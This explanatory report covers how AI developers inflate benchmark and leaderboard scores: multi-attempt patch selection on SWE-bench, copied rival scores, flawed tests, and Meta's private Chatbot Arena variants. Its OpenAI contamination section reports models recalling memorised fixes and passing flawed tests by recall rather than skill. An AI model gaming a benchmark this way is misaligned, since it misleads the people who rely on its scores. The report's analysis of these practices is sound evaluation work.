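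The agent never sees the hidden tests, but anyone can run the tests that come with the projects. This makes coding better suited than most subjects to selecting among several attempts. Someone with ten patches can run the project's tests on all of them and throw out the ones that break something, without calling the model again.

This filter lets many bad patches through, though. Regression tests also pass on the unrepaired code, so a patch that changes nothing will pass all of them. They can show that a patch breaks existing behavior, but not that it fixes the bug, so the developer still needs another selector to choose among the remaining patches.

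### Anthropic's high-compute scores

Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with two scores on SWE-bench Verified, one for a single attempt and one that it called "high compute". Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) describes how it obtained the second:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at each issue, using a simple harness with tools for running commands, editing files and planning.
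2. Software discards every patch that breaks the project's visible regression tests.
3. A scoring model ranks the remaining patches, and the system submits the one with the highest rank.

The method raised the score from 63.7% to 70.3%, a gain of about 32 issues. Both figures cover only the 489 issues that worked on Anthropic's computers. To match the official leaderboard, Anthropic counted the other 11 as failures in its main single-attempt score, which lowers it to about 62.3%. Comparing 62.3% with 70.3% gives a gain of 8 points, but 1.4 of those points come from leaving out the 11 issues.

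Anthropic used the same method for its Claude 4 models in May 2025, this time on all 500 issues, according to its *Introducing Claude 4*. Verdent, a company that makes coding agents, gives a similar pair of scores for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its page *Claude Sonnet 5*. The open-source project OpenHands also tried the approach, training a critic model to predict whether an attempt would pass the tests and using it to choose among five attempts, according to its *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*.

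| System | One attempt | Several attempts and a selector | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (489 issues) | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 |
| OpenHands, five attempts | 60.6% | 66.4% | 5.8 |

Anthropic's two announcements mention only "multiple" attempts, so outsiders can't work out what the extra points cost. OpenHands made 2,000 extra attempts, four at each of 500 issues, and solved about 29 more issues, so each additional issue took about 69 attempts. The gain grew with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each further doubling would add about the same number of points for twice the money.

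The two Claude 4 models were practically tied with one attempt each, but Opus 4 cost five times as much per token. If the models used similar numbers of tokens, a customer could buy about five attempts from Sonnet 4 for the price of one from Opus 4. The scoring model was internal to Anthropic, though, so the customer would have needed another way to choose among the attempts and might not have reached 80.2%.

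Anthropic's Claude 4 announcement also notes that its comparison scores for OpenAI's models cover only the 477 issues that OpenAI had run. A score of 70% on 477 issues would fall to 66.8% if the missing 23 counted as failures. That difference of 3.2 percentage points is about half the gain from parallel attempts.

### Entries that combine models

Companies that build coding agents on other companies' models can use the best model for each part of the job. Augment's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified* (2025) describes how the start-up reached 65.4% in March 2025 by combining models from two rival developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote several candidate patches for each issue. OpenAI's o1 then read the issue and the patches and picked the solution that most of the patches agreed on. Counting identical answers would rarely work for code, because two correct patches can look quite different.

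Augment found that o1 was a couple of percent better at choosing among patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had written them. It put the total gain from such techniques at 3–8% but gave no dollar cost. The entry that took the top published place on the leaderboard used this method, but Augment considered it too expensive for real use and so stopped developing it.

Augment tried using a second agent to find and repair damage done by the first agent's patch. The second agent fixed some regressions but also introduced bugs into correct patches, and the score did not improve. Augment concluded that the quality of the underlying model mattered most and that better prompts soon stopped helping. It also reported that many changes its customers liked had no effect on the score, and that simple text search was enough to find the right file in the benchmark's projects but not in some customers' much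 larger code bases.

ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as patch writers for its agent Trae. It used the same kind of regression filter as Anthropic and then had a model select from the patches that passed.

A harness can matter as much as a large number of attempts. Builder Daily's *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* summarises a 2026 paper by Kim, Yang and Niu, who had Claude Opus 4.5 make many attempts in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small harness. Their system condenses each attempt into a short record of its hypotheses, progress and failures, then compares the records in a knockout tournament and uses them to guide new attempts. The score rose from 70.9% to 77.6%. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for the same model, so the extra compute did not make up for whatever differences there were between the two set-ups.

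### Simple retries and cheaper agents

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) tested whether the added complexity of leading coding agents was worth the money, using HumanEval, an older set of short programming problems. It compared three agents with simple baselines, such as asking the model again when its program failed the example tests. Reflexion has a model criticise its own mistakes, LDB has it trace its program step by step, and LATS has it search through a tree of possible solutions. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the baselines did at least as well at about one fiftieth of the cost.

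Kapoor and colleagues also checked whether agent benchmarks guarded against tuning to the test. Of 17 benchmarks, 7 had no held-out tasks, and another 5 held out tasks of the wrong kind. For example, a benchmark for agents that should work on any website needs to hold out whole websites, not just extra tasks on the same ones.

These results are now history as far as the particular agents go, but Kapoor and others went on to build the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at Princeton, which reports cost beside accuracy. HAL ran nine models on nine benchmarks in shared harnesses. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. Hugging Face's article gives two examples of how little the price of a run revealed about its quality:

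| Benchmark | More expensive agent | Cheaper agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 40% for $1,577 | 42% for $171 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 28.5% for $2,828 | 57.6% for $1,686 |

The agents in each row differed in both model and harness, so the figures can't show which was responsible. HAL also found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. On a 50-issue sample of SWE-bench Verified, one run cost between $4 and $1,600. At those rates, a single attempt at each of the full 500 issues would cost up to about $16,000, and making several attempts at each would multiply that.

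The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) team read the agents' logs as well as their scores and found problems with the tests and harnesses. On the airline part of tau-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original tasks. One tau-bench harness leaked data from the benchmark, and HAL removed it in December 2025. Correcting such problems can change a score more than switching to a new model. HAL's provider page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% on the original airline tasks and at 71.8% on a cleaned-up version.

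The same group later studied reliability, which includes whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. On the cleaned airline tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but reliability rose only from 0.81 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. By April 2026, HAL had paused its tests of new models to work on reliability. Hugging Face's article estimates that running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000.

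### Margins of three or four issues

By early 2026 the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified were too close to rank the models. The formula from the first section gives a standard error of 1.8 points for a score of 80% on 500 issues, so the 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. *SWE-bench Verified*, a list on There's AI For That of scores that developers reported themselves, has five models from four companies between 80.2% and 80.9%, a range of three or four issues. Comparing the models issue by issue would be more precise, but the list gives only total scores.

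Small changes in procedure can easily move a score by more than 0.7 points:

- ByteDance's single-attempt scores for the same model varied by 1.4 to 2.6 points.
- Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found a gap of up to 1.2 points when it ran one model in one harness but bought access from different cloud providers.
- Verdent's agent scored 82% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a random sample of 100 issues and 76.1% on all 500. The two runs may have used different reasoning settings, but a sample of 100 also has a standard error of about 4 points.

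A prompt change reversed the order of two Claude models. Anthropic reported scores of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.8% for its successor, Opus 4.6. With a changed prompt, Opus 4.6 reached 81.42%, the figure used in Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*.

In February 2026 SWE-bench's organisers ran the current models in one small shared harness. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the blogger Simon Willison welcomed this because the results did not come from the labs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that Epoch AI upgraded its own harness and raised its token limits the same month, and that the scores of the models it retested rose significantly.

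### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 issues that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the issues. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests were too narrow and rejected patches that worked. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the issue description. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

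In one task with narrow tests, the issue asked that a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The human programmer had written a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by name. The issue description did not mention that name, so a working patch failed if its function was called something else. In a task with wide tests, the human fix had dealt with three separate issues. The AI system was given the description of only one of them but had to pass the tests for all three.

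OpenAI chose hard issues, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it comes to about 82 of the 500 issues, or 16%. A system that solved every issue except these would score 83.6%, and the leaders were already within 3 points of that.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. The projects are public, so their repaired code and release notes can end up in training data. OpenAI noticed this first in its own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, adding 6.2 points to its score. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

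OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns about what they remembered of each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone. GPT-5 knew the answers and could have given them away, but a second model checked the strongest cases for this. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but the experiment did not measure how many points this gained them.

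Other companies kept reporting scores on the benchmark. Anthropic announced 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. If OpenAI's count is right, Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 of the 82 flawed tasks. The model may have memorized solutions or become good at guessing what the tests would check. Some of the tasks may also have been solvable, since o3 had only failed to solve them consistently. None of these explanations makes a high score a good measure of programming skill.

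OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it also found some contamination, but less often, and no model could recite a complete fix.

### Four launches in one week

By September 2026 developers had moved on to newer tests. One was DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks from the company Datacurve (not the earlier model DeepSWE-preview). In a single week, four companies each released a model and published its DeepSWE score: 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Marie (2026) warns in a newsletter article, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, that these scores do not come from one controlled experiment, even though they look like four places on a leaderboard.

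The top three would have been too close to separate even in a controlled experiment. Version 1.1 of DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to the consultancy Tenten, so a score of 74% has a standard error of about 4 points. Muse Spark led GPT-6 Astra by one or two tasks.

Muse Spark 1.3's score also came from a "max" reasoning setting that customers could not use yet, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. Meta was still testing the setting's safety. The table in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists the previous version at 55.0%, one reasoning setting lower. The 20-point improvement therefore reflects both a new model and a higher setting.

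Each company took much of its comparison table from other sources. Marie found in the methodology notes that Google and Meta had both taken their rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard. OpenAI's table listed the same 67.4% for Fable 5.1 as Anthropic's documents. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, it included four of Anthropic's figures (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3) and Google's 19.1 for Gemini. Marie considers these matches strong evidence that OpenAI copied the numbers instead of running the tests.

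Copying explains why many scores agreed across the tables. Where the companies used different sources, the same model could get very different scores:

| Benchmark | Model | One source | Another source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% (Anthropic) | 50.3% (Meta) |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% (Anthropic) | 46.7% (Meta) |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% (Anthropic) | 68.3% (Meta) |
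| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.4–90.8% (Google) | 81.3% (Vals AI) |

Meta's figures are on its model page. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, reproduces Anthropic's AutomationBench results. IntuitionLabs gives the Terminal-Bench figures, including those from Vals AI, an independent tester.

Marie thinks the AutomationBench gap is too large to reflect the models alone, and suggests that the benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring rules differed. Scoring rules can have effects of this size. Meta reports that Opus 5 scored 68.3% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit and 31.4% when only finished tasks counted.

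Both companies put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, so each table may be a fair comparison by itself, but combining scores from the two can mislead. Meta reported 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3, slightly less than its figure for Opus 5. Someone who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic's table instead would conclude that Muse Spark was almost twice as good.

### Newly tuned systems and older rivals

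A company that launches a model can choose its harness, prompt and reasoning setting, and can run the test as often as it likes. It usually has less control over the rival scores in its table, which may be months old or come from a harness that does not suit the rival's model. Marie thinks reusing a published score is legitimate if the source is clear and the test was the same, since a company that reruns a competitor's model may run it badly. The problem is that the company's own setup has had much more tuning than the rival's.

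Changing the harness alone can raise a model's score by more than the score gaps between the four launches. Marie cites work on SWE-agent, an early coding harness, that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model. Developers also tune harnesses for other agent benchmarks. For tau-bench, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet extra instructions on using a planning tool and raised the limit from 30 steps to 100. The higher limit probably mattered little, because most attempts finished within 30 steps and only one went past 50.

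Reasoning settings can make an even bigger difference. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum, according to Digital Applied (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 5–6% at every setting. An old low-effort score would therefore greatly understate Fable 5's performance but barely affect GPT-5.5's result. Anthropic averaged its own scores over five runs at maximum effort and took its competitors' figures from their published documents.

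Luck adds to the advantage. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run, a company that publishes the best of five equally good configurations will score about 2.3 points higher on average than an equally good rival with one run. Muse Spark led Opus 5 by only 1.4 points in Meta's DeepSWE comparison. There is no evidence that Meta selected its result this way, but a table of final scores would not show whether it had.

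The companies sometimes published figures that did not flatter them. Meta's AutomationBench score for Opus 5 was nearly twice the one Anthropic had published, and it put Opus 5 ahead of Meta's own Muse Spark. According to Tenten, Meta also used the best available settings for rival models. Anthropic reported 67.4% for Fable 5.1, which was lower than the 74.0% that Google and Meta had taken from Datacurve's leaderboard for Opus 5, an older Anthropic model. Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* confirms the 74.0% figure in Google's table. Either Fable 5.1 was worse than Opus 5 at these tasks, or Anthropic had tested it under harder conditions.

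Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, ranked the models quite differently. Fable 5.1, which had the lowest of the four DeepSWE scores, came first with 66 points on its Intelligence Index, which covers more than coding. The version of Muse Spark 1.3 available to customers scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

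## Private model variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes, without an answer key or software tests. In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Researchers at UC Berkeley started the site in 2023. It has since become a company, which renamed itself LMArena and then Arena.

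Developers can gain points on Chatbot Arena by testing several versions of a model, much as they gain points on coding leaderboards by sampling several patches from one model. Shortly before a launch, a developer usually has several versions of the new model that differ in the last stages of training. It can enter all of them under codenames, wait for visitors to vote on each, and release the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n selection in which volunteer voters do much of the extra work.

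### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would be misleading, because a model can win often by meeting weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning the results of pairwise contests into ratings. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

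The 400 is a convention from chess. If A leads B by 100 points, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), so A should win 64% of their battles. Arena's software looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable.

The method can also compare models that have never been matched directly. If A beats B 60% of the time, A is about 70 points ahead of B. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A is about 141 points ahead of C and should beat it 69% of the time.

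Models near the top have similar ratings. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model won 58% of its battles with the 20th, which corresponds to a lead of only 56 points, or about 3 points per place. A rating based on 3,000 votes against equally good opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, and one based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11, so luck alone can move a model several places.

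### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because Maverick seemed worse than some models ranked below it. Visitors to the site had been voting on a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had "optimized for conversationality" and did not release.

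Chatbot Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the battles to show which answers had won, and added the released version to the site. TechCrunch reported at the time that it ranked 32nd. This was 30 places below the customised model, a gap much too large to be due to chance.

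The operators also promised to update their rules. Arena's policy in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets a developer have a model ranked up to two weeks before its public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the ranked and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

### The 27 variants

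At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested at least 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before the Llama 4 launch.

Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The others came from universities and a non-profit institute. The researchers became interested when they noticed that a Cohere model, Aya Expanse, was appearing in fewer battles than commercial rivals. They asked the organisers about this in November 2024 and learned that some developers were testing several variants privately.

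The study covers about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. The public data leave out private models, so the team collected another 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. The answers are sometimes wrong, so the counts of private variants are approximate. They are probably also too low, because the team could only count the variants it encountered.

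Meta had 27 private variants, all in March, and Google had 10. Amazon was the other heavy user. Reka, a start-up, had one, and Cohere had four, which the researchers had entered for their own experiments. They found none from academic labs. They found another 16 Meta variants on a separate leaderboard for models that read images, bringing Meta's total to 43.

The count covers only three months, which included the preparations for Llama 4, so other companies may have tested just as heavily before their own launches. Singh and colleagues point to a week in November 2024 when a Gemini model from Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI overtook it on the 20th, and a different Gemini model took the lead on the 21st. They consider this unlikely unless Google already had several variants in testing. The evidence is circumstantial, but the inference is plausible because Google could not have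 trained a new model in a day.

### What a developer gains by choosing

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants had an average rating of 1200. Publishing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points, which is nearly the gap between first and 20th place in the figures from Hays and colleagues. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several variants and publish the best.

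The researchers also ran a test on Chatbot Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice, without telling the organisers that the two entries were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

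Arena published a point-by-point reply, objecting most strongly to the simulation, which showed a gain of about 100 points in an earlier version of the paper. A summary box in the paper still gives that figure, for 10 variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, explains that the simulation had drawn scores from a bell curve, so the result depended entirely on how wide the researchers had made the curve. In the operators' own simulation, which used real Arena data, the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each gained only about 11 points, close to the gain expected from a standard error of 6 points.

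Arena also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, and complained that the researchers had left the intervals out. The paper now includes them. They extend about 21 points on either side of each score. Two identical models with intervals that wide would differ by 12 points on average, so the 17-point gap between the copies is unremarkable, even though it put one five places above the other.

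The two versions of the 32B model scored 38 points apart. Their intervals also overlap, but chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one of them. In their note, the operators distinguish this kind of gain from luck. They argue that if variants really differ, picking the best one is not a distortion, and that helping developers do so is part of a benchmark's job.

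The distinction between luck and real differences among variants accounts for most of the gap between the two sides' numbers. For the best of 20 variants to score 50 points above their average, the scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points. The other 47 would come from real differences in how much voters like the variants, and would remain after more voting. So Arena can be right that luck adds little, and Singh and colleagues can also be right that testing many variants is a large advantage.

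The advantage may be unfair to a rival that enters only one version, because it cannot choose among several. The variant that wins the most votes is also not necessarily the best at other tasks, as was the case with Meta's experimental Maverick.

Arena first responded on X, arguing that its policy stopped developers from simply reporting their highest test score because it published a score only for the model that a developer released. Willison was disappointed by this answer because a developer could still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the others unpublished. He thought this rewarded gaming and hid useful information about how good each company was at building models.

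### Who knew about private testing

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. Arena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. Arena also said it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The researchers counted four for Cohere, but Arena's figure includes models that read images, so the two counts don't contradict each other.

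LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* told developers that they could test unreleased models under anonymous labels, so the practice was public. But Arena also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old text was unclear on this point. Nobody has established how many small developers and university groups knew they could enter ten variants at once.

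### Votes and prompts as training data

Battles give developers visitors' prompts as well as their votes. A company that serves its model through its own API sees every prompt sent to it, while a developer whose model runs on somebody else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Entering more variants brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

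Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models another 8.9%. One reason was that the site showed some models more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no Reka model took part in more than 3.3%.

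Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, putting the share at 40.9%. That disagreement was over what counts as open, and it is more or less settled. The 8.8% figure counted only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models to the researchers' own estimate gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

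To test whether the data helps, the researchers then fine-tuned a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters three times, changing only the share of training data from Arena battles. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the versions on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam from the Gemini launch.

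| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Training on Arena prompts helps partly because many prompts recur. Among about 197,000 prompts that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December reappeared word for word in January.

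Arena objected that the 112% gain does not apply to the live leaderboard because ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. That correlation was measured on ordinary models and could be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment makes a substantial advantage on the live leaderboard plausible, but the size of that advantage is unknown because the researchers did not test the three versions there. MMLU is a narrow check on whether the gain carries over to other work, since it tests knowledge and not conversation.

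### Retired models

Arena regularly retires older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones.

Retiring models can distort the ratings of those that remain. The Bradley–Terry method compares models through their shared opponents, which works only if the contests stay similar. Chatbot Arena's prompts have changed a lot, with Russian prompts growing from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but retired in 2023 keeps a rating based mostly on English prompts, and some of that error carries over to the rating of every model it played against. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the mix of tasks shifted halfway through, and retiring one model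 at that point changed the final order of all four.

Arena agreed to mark retired models and now keeps a public list of them. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena also began giving less weight in July 2025 to battles between models that meet often, so that heavily sampled models no longer dominate the calculation. Retired models still receive no votes on newer prompts.

### Near-copies of one model

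Hays and colleagues, at MIT, studied a developer that publicly releases all its models, some of which are copies or near-copies, such as two snapshots from the same training run. They assumed that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, the most favourable case for Arena's method, and proved that copies can still help the developer.

Suppose two companies have equally good models at the top of the leaderboard. With one entry each, each company has a 50% chance of coming first. If one company enters a second copy of its model, it has two of the three equally good entries and a two-thirds chance of coming first. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery ticket effect. The copy receives its own votes, so chance affects its score separately, and the company benefits from whichever entry scores higher.

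A copy also affects every model's rating, because other models now have to play against it. This can help or hurt the company, but Hays and colleagues proved that the effect is small when there are many votes. Copying is useful when a model has a realistic chance of winning but isn't certain to win. This can include models that aren't contenders for first place overall, since companies also compete to have the best open-weight model, for example, or the best cheap one.

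Hays and colleagues propose a ranking method called You-Rank-We-Rank:

1. Each company submits a ranking of its own models, from best to worst.
2. Arena collects votes and calculates ratings as usual.
3. If the votes put a company's models in a different order from the company's own ranking, all the models in question get the lowest of their ratings.

For example, suppose a company enters a model and a copy, and ranks the original first. If the original gets 1510 and the copy 1490, the ratings match the company's ranking and both stand. If the original gets 1490 and the copy 1510, both get 1490. In either case the company's best rating is the one the original earned, so adding the copy doesn't help. Under the present method, the company's best rating would be 1510 in both cases.

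The penalty has to be the lowest rating rather than the average. Averaging would put both models at 1500 in the second case, and the copy would still have helped. A related method for academic peer review, in which authors rank their own papers, uses something close to an average.

Some advantage can remain, because the copy still influences the other ratings. Hays and colleagues proved an upper limit on what a company can gain by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes would halve it. If companies know which of their models is better, the method also makes the overall ranking more accurate, because it adds information that isn't in the votes.

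You-Rank-We-Rank alone would have done little about Meta's 27 variants, because a company that withdraws 26 of them and publishes one has only one model left to rank. The method would work against private testing only if Arena also counted the withdrawn variants. For identical copies, a simpler remedy might be to declare a tie whenever two models' confidence intervals overlap. Arena publishes the intervals, but it did not allow ties in the ranking when Hays and colleagues wrote their paper.

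### The rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant, including withdrawn ones, and to set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time per company. Arena has done neither. Its October 2026 rules let developers test multiple variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints", but give no maximum number. Arena tests each variant under its own codename until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it, and reports the result privately. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot withdraw it, and Arena will publish the score.

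Arena now flags more of the scores that may be partly due to luck than it first promised. In its reply to the study, it planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. Since 18 September 2025, it has marked the score of every model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes, though its rules don't specify how many.

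New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck in the old ones. If Arena keeps the old votes, an 11-point bonus from the first 3,000 would fall to 5.5 points after another 3,000, and to about 1 point after 27,000 more. A developer that wants attention at launch gets most of it while the score is still preliminary.

Arena's rules also allow unreleased models to take part in up to 80% of battles. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Arena gives the developers of unreleased models conversation data from these tests to help improve the models. It says that it normally samples public models with equal probability, apart from adjustments for leaderboard quality and user experience. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the rules, gave more frequent sampling of new and leading models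 as an example of such an adjustment. The October version omits this example.

The April rules let developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, when Arena tested their public models. This option no longer appears in the October rules.

Arena has also corrected for biases in the votes. In March 2026 it started turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the earlier answers in the conversation came from the same company as the model. Since May it has estimated both effects along with the ratings and subtracted them.

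### Arena's business

When Singh and colleagues wrote their paper, Chatbot Arena was a free community project that had started at a university. On 16 September 2025, two days before it introduced the preliminary label, LMArena launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, for companies that build or use models. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use.

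Arena's annualised revenue was $30 million in January 2026, when it announced a $150 million funding round. By June, annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October, the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

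When LMArena began offering paid evaluations, it promised "no preferential treatment" for any model, whether commercial or open, public or unreleased. Singh and colleagues' data end five months before the paid service began, so they can't show whether LMArena has kept that promise. But LMArena now earns more when AI companies test more, which gives it a financial reason to avoid a strict limit on private variants.

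## How developers decide when another point is worth its cost

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on benchmark runs, so most of the dollar figures in these cases are outsiders' estimates based on list prices. The cases still show what the extra effort gained, what limited it and who paid for it.

| Case | Extra effort and gain | What limited it | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netflix Prize | Blending hundreds of models; from 9.44% to 10.09% in the last year | One scored entry a day | Contestants and their employers; Netflix paid the prizes |
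| Baidu on ImageNet | At least 200 submissions; a lead of 0.22 points | Two submissions a week, which the team got around | Baidu |
| Gemini Ultra and Grok 3 | 32 or 64 answers per question; about 6 and 16 points | No outside limit | Google and xAI |
| o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 | 1,024 samples per puzzle instead of 6; 11.8 points | $10,000 for a leaderboard place | Not disclosed ($456,000 at list price) |
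| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's own memory tools; 36 points at maximum effort | $10,000 per run on paper | Not disclosed (about $17,000 at list price) |
| Coding leaderboards | Several attempts and a selector; about 5 to 7.5 points | The developer's budget | Developers |
| Chatbot Arena | Up to 27 private variants; about 50 rating points for the best of 20, in a simulation | The site's capacity and the supply of votes | Developers ran the models; visitors voted for free |

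The organisers' limits did little to stop companies with money. Baidu evaded the ImageNet limit for months. OpenAI's larger o3 run exceeded the $10,000 limit and so earned no official place, but OpenAI still got the publicity. Higher spending also does not reliably produce a larger gain. The memory tools on ARC-AGI-3 raised the score more than any of the sampling methods did, and they made the run cheaper.

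### One benchmark run or every customer request

Netflix never used the full blend of models that won the Netflix Prize, and the coding start-up Augment dropped the method that had taken it to the top of a leaderboard. Both companies judged that the extra accuracy was not worth the cost in a real product.

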